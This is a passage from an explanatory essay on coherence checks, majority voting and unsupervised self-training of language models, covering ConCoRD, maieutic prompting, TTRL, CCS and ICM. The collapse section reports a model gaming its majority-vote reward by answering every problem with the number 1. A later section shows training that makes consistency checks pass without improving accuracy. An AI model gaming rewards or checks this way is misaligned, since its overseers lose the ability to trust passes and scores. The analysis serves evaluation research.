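The medians add up to 0.9, although each sample adds up to 1. A check on the medians would therefore find a violation caused by taking medians. The means add up to 1 because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. For the same reason, means preserve any rule that requires one probability to be no larger than another.

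Averaging probabilities across samples can break the product rule even when each sample obeys it. Suppose one sample gives probabilities of 0.9 for A and 0.9 for B given A, which makes the probability of both 0.81. Another sample gives 0.1 and 0.1, which makes it 0.01. The means are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B given A, and 0.41 for both, but the product of the first two is 0.25. The remedy is to average only the probabilities of A and of both, then divide 0.41 by 0.5 to get 0.82 for B given A.

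In their check on Bayes' rule, Fluri and colleagues took the median of each probability separately, which can produce a violation even when every run is coherent. Suppose a model is run six times. In three runs it gives A and B 90% each, and each of them 90% given the other. In the other three it gives A 10%, B 50%, B given A 100%, and A given B 20%. Each run obeys Bayes' rule, but the medians of these four probabilities are 50%, 70%, 95% and 55%, and the violation score is 0.3, well above the threshold of 0.2. Real runs would have to vary a lot to have such an effect, so taking medians probably explains few of the violations they found, but their control didn't test for it.

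### Choosing answers together

Some methods look for the set of answers that does best on both mutual consistency and the probability the model assigns to each answer. ArbitrageForecaster does something similar with forecasts. For factual questions, Mitchell and colleagues built ConCoRD, a program that works in three steps.

1. A question-answering model proposes one or more answers to each question, with probabilities.
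2. A second model, trained to recognise implications and contradictions, compares answers to different questions in pairs.
3. A solver picks one answer to each question so as to maximise a score for the whole set.

The score for a set of answers is the product of p/(1 − p) for each answer, where p is the answer's probability. If two chosen answers conflict, the score is also multiplied by 1 − c, where c is the second model's confidence that they conflict. In an example from the paper, a model's top answer is Tbilisi for the capitals of both Afghanistan and Georgia. Suppose it gives Tbilisi 55% and Kabul 45% for Afghanistan, and Tbilisi 80% for Georgia, and that c is 0.9. Choosing Tbilisi twice scores 1.22 × 4 × 0.1, or 0.49. Choosing Kabul and Tbilisi scores 0.82 × 4, or 3.3, so the solver changes the first answer to Kabul.

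A majority vote on the Afghanistan question would have returned Tbilisi no matter how many samples it used. The answer about Georgia provides evidence that the vote lacks. Checking answers against each other can also spread a mistake. If a model is very confident that a whale is a fish and less confident that it nurses its young, the solver may replace the correct answer about nursing with a false one.

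On BeliefBank, a collection of simple facts mostly about animals and plants, ConCoRD raised a question-answering model's F1 score from 0.83 to 0.91. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model wrongly answers yes or misses a correct yes, which matters here because most correct answers are no. The share of applicable rules the answers satisfied rose from 0.84 to 0.92.

ConCoRD did better with relations predicted by the second model than with rules collected by people, which gave an F1 of 0.86. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that filtering out uncertain relations helped. Another likely reason is that the collected rules, as the paper describes them, are all implications, while the second model also detects contradictions. When the researchers removed the contradictions, F1 fell to 0.83.

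The gains were smaller on questions about images. ConCoRD raised accuracy from 65.6% to 70.6% for one model and from 78.4% to 80.4% for another. An oracle choosing between each model's two best answers would have scored 82.4% and 88.2%, so ConCoRD closed less than a third of the gap in each case. The researchers used questions with known answers to decide how much weight to give coherence relative to the first model's probabilities, and an official without such questions would have to guess.

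In *Maieutic Prompting* (2022), Jung, Welleck and colleagues applied the idea to a single true-or-false statement. They asked GPT-3 to explain why the statement is true and why it is false, then asked whether each explanation was true and whether its negation was true. If GPT-3 gave opposite verdicts, they kept the explanation. If it gave the same verdict twice, they asked for explanations of that explanation, and dropped it along with them if none passed the same check. A solver then chose the truth values that best fitted the remaining statements and the relations between them.

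The paper compares this method with majority voting over 20 samples from the same model. The method generated at most 18 explanations per statement, but it also needed extra queries to test them.

| Test | Direct answer | Majority of 20 | Maieutic prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Com2Sense (common sense) | 58.1% | 61.4% | 72.5% |
| CSQA 2.0 (common sense) | 54.1% | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| CREAK (facts and common sense) | 60.3% | 70.5% | 85.2% |

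These large gains over voting come partly from a separate model, trained on human-labelled examples, that judged which explanations implied or contradicted each other. When the researchers used GPT-3's probabilities instead, accuracy on Com2Sense fell to 65.6%, so the separate model accounts for more than half of the lead over voting. The further round of explanations also mattered, since accuracy with only one round was 61.3%, practically the same as with voting.

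A model can give true and coherent explanations for a wrong answer. Six specialists read the explanations that the method had accepted for 50 wrongly answered questions, and rated them entirely factual in 42% of cases. Jung and colleagues add that many of these questions had no clear-cut answer, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable alternatives.

Later methods draw their evidence from different sources. *FactReasoner* (2025) estimates how each claim in a long answer relates logically to retrieved documents, then calculates the probability that the claim is true given those documents. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) uses the model's own answers. It asks the model for a verdict on a statement and on its negation, then shows it both verdicts and asks for a final one that follows the logical rule relating the two statements. *From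 Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) cautions that enforcing logical rules, as its own method does, doesn't guarantee that the underlying judgments are correct.

Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, combine sampling and joint selection more directly. Their method starts with provisional answers to a group of questions. It then repeatedly picks one question at random, shows the model the other questions with their current answers in random order, and samples a new answer. After many rounds, answers that fit badly with the rest tend to disappear.

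Experiments tested this by having a model label claims as true or false, 64 at a time. When Llama-3.1-8B judged whether solutions to GSM8K problems were correct, its accuracy was 53.3% with one claim at a time, 79.2% when it labelled all 64 in a single pass, and 88.8% with repeated resampling. Most of the improvement came from labelling the claims together. Across two models and two sets of questions, resampling raised accuracy by 2.4 to 9.6 points over the single pass.

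It also beat Internal Coherence Maximisation, a 2025 method that searches for the set of labels in which each label is most probable given the others. But Choi and colleagues removed that method's logical checks because they thought the checks depended on known answers, so the comparison is with a reduced version of the method.

A stable result from this procedure doesn't show that the model's original probabilities were coherent. The model's probability for A given B and its probability for B given A may not fit any single joint distribution. Choi and colleagues point out that the resampling still settles into a unique long-run distribution as long as every answer always has a nonzero probability, and they describe that distribution as a compromise among the model's conflicting probabilities.

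### When a model reviews its own work

Many automated systems ask a model to write something and then ask the same model to check it. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, by Mancoridis and Hitzig, tests whether a model applies a concept the same way when writing and when checking. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and then answers the rewritten question. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line on a football pitch and listed its attributes, but when asked to review the list, it denied that the line had all of them.

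The researchers ran 3,951 such tests on ten models, covering 491 concepts. Because guessing produces more agreement on some tests than on others, they adjusted the scores for chance with the formula Goel and colleagues used to measure similarity between models. On a yes-or-no test, 80% agreement becomes a score of 0.6. On the "none of the above" test, GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, barely above chance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71.

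Here too, repetition served as a control. The researchers reran 200 tests five times each, and on average 92.3% of the runs matched the most common result. With two possible results and five runs, this figure can't fall below 60%, so it makes the results look a little more consistent than they are. But it suggests that randomness explains only a minority of the disagreements.

Models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more mistakes from a collection of medical mistakes confirmed by physicians, even after the researchers controlled for scores on a medical exam. In their statistical model, an increase of 0.1 in adjusted agreement was associated with about 12% higher odds of a mistake (p = 0.036).

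This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The relationship holds between models, but only ten were tested, and it practically disappears within each model (p = 0.66). So a model's agreement on a particular concept doesn't help predict whether it will make mistakes with that concept. Much of the relationship also depends on one of the twelve tests, in which models write and then judge a correct answer with incomplete reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that a general tendency to approve may also have affected the scores.

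Agreement can still leave a mistake undetected. Suppose a model advises a patient with chest pain but omits the symptoms that should send him to hospital. If it left them out by accident, a review based on the right concept of triage should notice. If its concept of triage doesn't include them, a consistent model will apply the same incomplete concept in the review and approve the advice. The medical data don't test this explanation directly, because they record whether models made the mistakes, not whether their reviews caught them. Mancoridis and Hitzig advise using the scores to identify models that may need human oversight or an outside evaluation instead of reviewing their own work, which is sensible whether or not the explanation is right.

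## Training a model on agreement or on consistency

So far the official has measured agreement and consistency in finished models. Developers can also train a model to increase either one, without an answer key. Such training can make the model more accurate, but it also changes how much she can infer from a high vote share or a passed check.

### Rewarding the majority answer

In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's responses and adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. For mathematics, the score usually comes from an answer key. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the key with a majority vote over the model's own answers. The method is called test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions, without their answers.

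1. Draw 64 samples for a question.
2. Treat the most common final answer as correct.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every sample with that answer and 0 to the rest.
4. Adjust the model using 32 of the samples.

The next vote comes from the adjusted model, so the labels change during training. The table shows the accuracy of a single sample before and after training. AMC is a school mathematics competition, easier than AIME, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH.

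| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% to 40.2% | 35.6% to 68.1% | 46.7% to 83.4% | 29.1% to 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% to 24.0% | 32.6% to 59.3% | 55.8% to 83.2% | 33.2% to 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% to 10.0% | 23.3% to 32.3% | 48.6% to 63.7% | 30.8% to 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, no extended reasoning | 26.9% to 46.7% | 57.8% to 69.1% | 82.3% to 89.3% | 48.1% to 53.0% |

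These are large gains, and on MATH-500 the 7-billion-parameter model came close to a version trained on the same questions with the correct answers. The only score in the table that fell was on GPQA Diamond, where that model started barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of those of medium difficulty. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy on those problems was 71.2%. The untrained model probably often ran on until it reached the limit, or never stated its answer in the expected form. Rewarding the majority answer would correct either fault, even on questions where the majority is wrong.

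### One question with a wrong majority

Suppose the correct answer to a yes-or-no question is "no", but a model answers "yes" 60% of the time. In a vote of 64 samples, "no" wins only about 4% of the time, so training on the majority answer nearly always rewards "yes".

How far a round moves the model depends on the training settings. If training maximises the average reward minus β times a penalty for departing from the previous version (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the new probability of answer a is proportional to

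p(a) · exp(r(a)/β),

where p(a) is its old probability and r(a) its reward. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by exp(1/β). The table takes this factor to be 2 and assumes that "yes" wins every vote.

| Rounds of training | Samples that answer "yes" | Accuracy of one sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 92.3% | 7.7% |
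| 5 | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

As training continues, agreement among the model's answers approaches 100% while accuracy approaches zero. The model's answers used to differ, but now it almost always gives the same wrong one, so the official no longer sees the disagreement that might have been a warning.

If the correct answer had started at 60%, training would have raised accuracy to 100% by the same calculation. The mixed test in the section on majority voting has easy questions (85% accuracy) and hard ones (40%). Before training, the most probable answer to each question has an average share of 75%. If training sharpens the model's answers to each question separately, that share rises to 100%, but the accuracy of one sample falls from 67% to 60%.

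After training, the official can also no longer use the vote share to tell right answers from wrong ones. Before training, the leading answer had a share of about 85% on the questions where it was right and 60% on those where it was wrong. Afterwards its share is 100% on every question.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) argues that sharpening of this kind underlies all training on a model's own signals, including methods that reward low entropy instead of agreement with the majority. On this account, the sharpening succeeds when the model's initial confidence matches correctness and fails badly when it doesn't.

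### Why wrong votes can still help

Zuo and colleagues found that after training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's single-sample accuracy on AMC was more than 20 points higher than the original model's accuracy with a 16-sample vote. Training on some questions must have improved its answers to others, because just making the model give its original majority answer to each question more often could never make a single sample more accurate than the original vote.

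Their own explanation for progress on hard questions is what they call a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, the first votes by Qwen2.5-Math-7B picked the right answer on only 37% of questions, but 92% of the individual rewards matched what an answer key would have given. If a wrong answer wins with share w and the correct answer has share c, a fraction

1 − w − c

of the rewards are right, because all the other wrong answers properly receive 0. The model's errors on AIME were very scattered, so w and c were both small. In the yes-or-no example they add up to 1, and every single reward is wrong.

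The 92% figure makes the signal look better than it is. When a wrong answer wins the vote, only samples with that answer earn a reward, and correct samples get zero like the rest. Training on that question still favours the wrong answer, no matter how many of the zeros went to other wrong answers. If a wrong vote helps, the more likely reason is that the rewarded samples share features with good responses to other questions, such as orderly working and a clearly stated answer. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) also looks for an explanation across questions, examining whether errors in the rewards have a component shared by a whole batch. It describes the question of when such training works as unsettled.

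### Collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used almost the same reward but trained on large sets of problems and tested on different ones. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on MATH or on old AIME problems did about as well as training with the answer key, and roughly doubled the model's original accuracy. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training with the answer key kept improving it. Accuracy also collapsed when the model trained on MATH for more than two passes.

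The model's reward rose sharply at the moment its accuracy fell. After 1,200 steps it answered every problem with a few incoherent words and the number 1 in a box. If all 32 samples answer 1, then 1 is the majority answer and every sample earns full marks, the same reward the model would earn by solving every problem correctly.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites a finding that training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently led to this kind of exploitation with 512 or more. The paper attributes the difference to the parameters that problems share. A change that moves all answers the same way, such as a preference for one number, gains reward on every problem at once, while a change that helps with one problem gains reward only there. The shared change's advantage therefore grows with the number of problems. Removing the shared direction stopped the collapse,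 and restoring it brought the collapse back. Sharing between problems would also explain how TTRL could exceed the original vote, since learning to state an answer clearly is also a shared change.

Small test sets are safer for this reason. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained on it directly. They suggest that the model soon settles on one answer to each problem, after which all its samples earn the same reward and it has nothing left to learn from. In another study, He and colleagues found that training on small sets avoided collapse even when the model's initial preferences were all wrong, though avoiding collapse doesn't make those preferences right.

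Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies on DAPO.

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a held-out 1% of the problems, about 174, for which they had the answers. That point was close to the best one for every other test.
- They took the votes once, from the original model, and kept those labels fixed. Accuracy was about as good as with changing labels and didn't collapse. A model that always answers 1 earns little from fixed labels, because few of them are 1.
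- They trained only on the third of the problems with the highest vote shares. This prevented collapse for three passes and roughly matched training on all of DAPO with the answer key.

Only the first remedy needs known answers, but none of the remedies corrects a majority answer that is wrong. Filtering for high vote shares also makes sense only where they correlate with correctness, as they do for this model in mathematics.

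Later researchers have mostly confirmed that the method is fragile. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), every model except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had problems under prolonged training, so results from mathematical Qwen models are a poor guide to other models. He et al. report the same rise and fall with every method they tried, and report that its timing depended more on the original model than on the engineering. *MS-TTRL* (2026) observes that most proposed improvements still depend on how often the model gives an answer. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that collapse is much less severe when an oracle decides which questions most need a true label.

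### A feature that reverses under negation

Consistency across questions can also serve as a training signal. The best-known early example, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a small program to read a model's internal state without changing the model. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) presented it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, hoping to find out what a model represents as true, whether or not its answers reflect it.

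For each yes-or-no question, CCS forms two statements, one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no". The model reads both, and the method records its internal activations, the numbers it computes along the way. It subtracts the average for all "yes" statements from each "yes" statement, and does the same for "no", so that the two words themselves no longer give the statements away. It then trains a probe, a simple formula that converts activations into a number between 0 and 1. If the probe gives p⁺ to the "yes" statement and p⁻ to the "no" statement, training minimises the average of

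(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is the negation rule from the forecasting checks. The second term penalises indecision. Without it, a probe that always gave 0.5 would have a loss of zero. With both terms, a pair of 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01. The reversed pair, 0.1 and 0.9, also has a loss of 0.01, so minimising the loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true".

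Burns and colleagues reasoned that few features inside a model other than truth would satisfy such a rule. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features can satisfy it. A probe can track any property that a question either has or lacks, such as mentioning a country. If it gives 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't, its loss is exactly zero on every pair, even though it has learned nothing about which answers are true.

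The feature the search finds then depends on what stands out in the model's activations. In some experiments, it could be whether a character in the prompt agreed with a statement. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove such distractions by grouping similar pairs and normalising each group separately. This can help with a particular distraction, but the most prominent remaining feature still may not be knowledge.

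### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second requirement to logical consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximisation or ICM, labels a collection of claims as true or false and then trains the model on its own labels. It looks for the set of labels D with the highest score

U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled claims) − I(D).

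Here yᵢ is the label of claim xᵢ, and P is the probability the model assigns to that label when shown the other claims and their labels. The sum is high when the labels are mutually predictable, meaning the model can infer each one from the rest. I(D) counts logical conflicts, and α sets the balance between the sum and I(D).

An example in the paper has two pairs of opposing claims. The first pair is that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying. The second pair makes the same comparisons between cheating on software tests and writing correct code. One claim in each pair must be true and the other false, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Mutual predictability favours labelling honesty and correct code as the harmless options, because those two labels fit one concept the model already has.

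Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so ICM starts by labeling about eight claims at random. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any conflicts. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, which helps it recover from bad initial labels.

The table compares models trained on ICM's labels with models trained on other labels, and with CCS. For Alpaca, the task is to say which of two replies is more helpful and harmless.

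| Task | CCS | ICM | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to GSM8K problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Judging answers in TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label per item) |

Wen and colleagues also used a variant of ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic reward model produced the scores, so they measure agreement with that model's standards.

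"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" includes a task designed to defeat ICM. The task counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, and ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connects the sun with the quality of a poem. Anthropic's summary of the research lists a second limitation, that ICM can't handle long inputs, since the model has to read many labelled examples at once.

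A 2026 follow-up by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found that showing a model examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between giving it no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. A method that reuses the model's own predictions as examples and enforces logical consistency closed 83% to 100% of it. Much of ICM's gain may therefore come from making the task clear to a model that could already do it.

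Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had labelled 256 examples, although they had confirmed the settings with Wen and colleagues. They also found a flaw in the TruthfulQA test. Its consistency rule used information about which answers really had the same truth value, which may have leaked information about the correct labels into a method that was supposed to have none.

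With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, correct labels raised accuracy by around ten points. The simple unsupervised methods mostly gained less or nothing, and some fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a large training run can teach a model something new, but not if the labels come from the model itself. They didn't test ICM at that size.

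Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS and a stand-in for ICM that needs less compute, among other methods, under harder conditions. The test closest to the official's concerns used political claims that fact-checkers had rated. When the prompt asked whether a claim was factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy. In another test, the methods were about as confident in their verdicts on political values, which have no correct answer, as in those on arithmetic.

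Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed, because people most want these methods where nobody has answers to check them against. A popular false belief about the economy could easily meet both of ICM's requirements, since the claims that follow from it predict each other and don't conflict.

Training on votes and training on coherence thus both depend on how good the pretrained model already is. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves a version of this for ICM and related methods, which succeed when the pretrained model is already a good approximation to the process that generated the data. Both kinds of training can bring out something the model represents but seldom expresses, but they can't correct an error that most samples share or that fits with the rest of the model's answers.

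### What a pass is worth after training

Two correct answers always pass a sound consistency check. A pass is informative only because some wrong pairs fail. If a share π of all pairs are entirely correct, and a share f of the others pass anyway, then

P(both correct | pass) = π / (π + (1 − π)f).

If half of a model's answer pairs contain an error and 30% of those pass a consistency check, a pass raises the chance that both answers are correct from 50% to 77%. If developers then train the model on this check until 95% of the faulty pairs pass, without making its answers more accurate, a pass raises the chance only to 51%.

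Training might also have raised π, as TTRL did in mathematics, but the official can't tell from the passes whether it did. A violation is still as conclusive as it was before training.

Training that rewards agreement also makes vote shares a less reliable guide to accuracy. If the official had found from old forecasts that answers with 90% of the votes were right 62% of the time, she would have to check again after any such training. Until then, votes from the model before that training are a safer guide, because their calibration hasn't changed.

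A check that was not used in training remains more informative, because a shortcut that satisfies one rule often breaks another. A model trained only on the negation rule could learn to answer 50% to everything, but those answers would violate the rule for conditional probabilities. ArbitrageForecaster, which adjusted forecasts without retraining a model, likewise became more consistent on the rules it targeted but not reliably on the rest. If 40% of the faulty pairs in the example pass a held-out check, a pass still raises the chance that a pair is sound from 50% to 71%.

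The consistency check has to be independent of the training rules and stay held out. If developers test 50 versions of a model and release the one with the fewest violations, they have optimised for the check without training on it. Wrong answers that are consistent with one another also pass held-out checks as easily as they pass the checks used in training.

Held-out questions with known answers don't have that weakness. In the DAPO experiment, the model's reward was highest when its answers were worthless, and 174 problems with an answer key were enough to show when to stop training. For inflation forecasts, the equivalent is questions about events after the model's training data ended, which are not used to train the model or to choose between versions.
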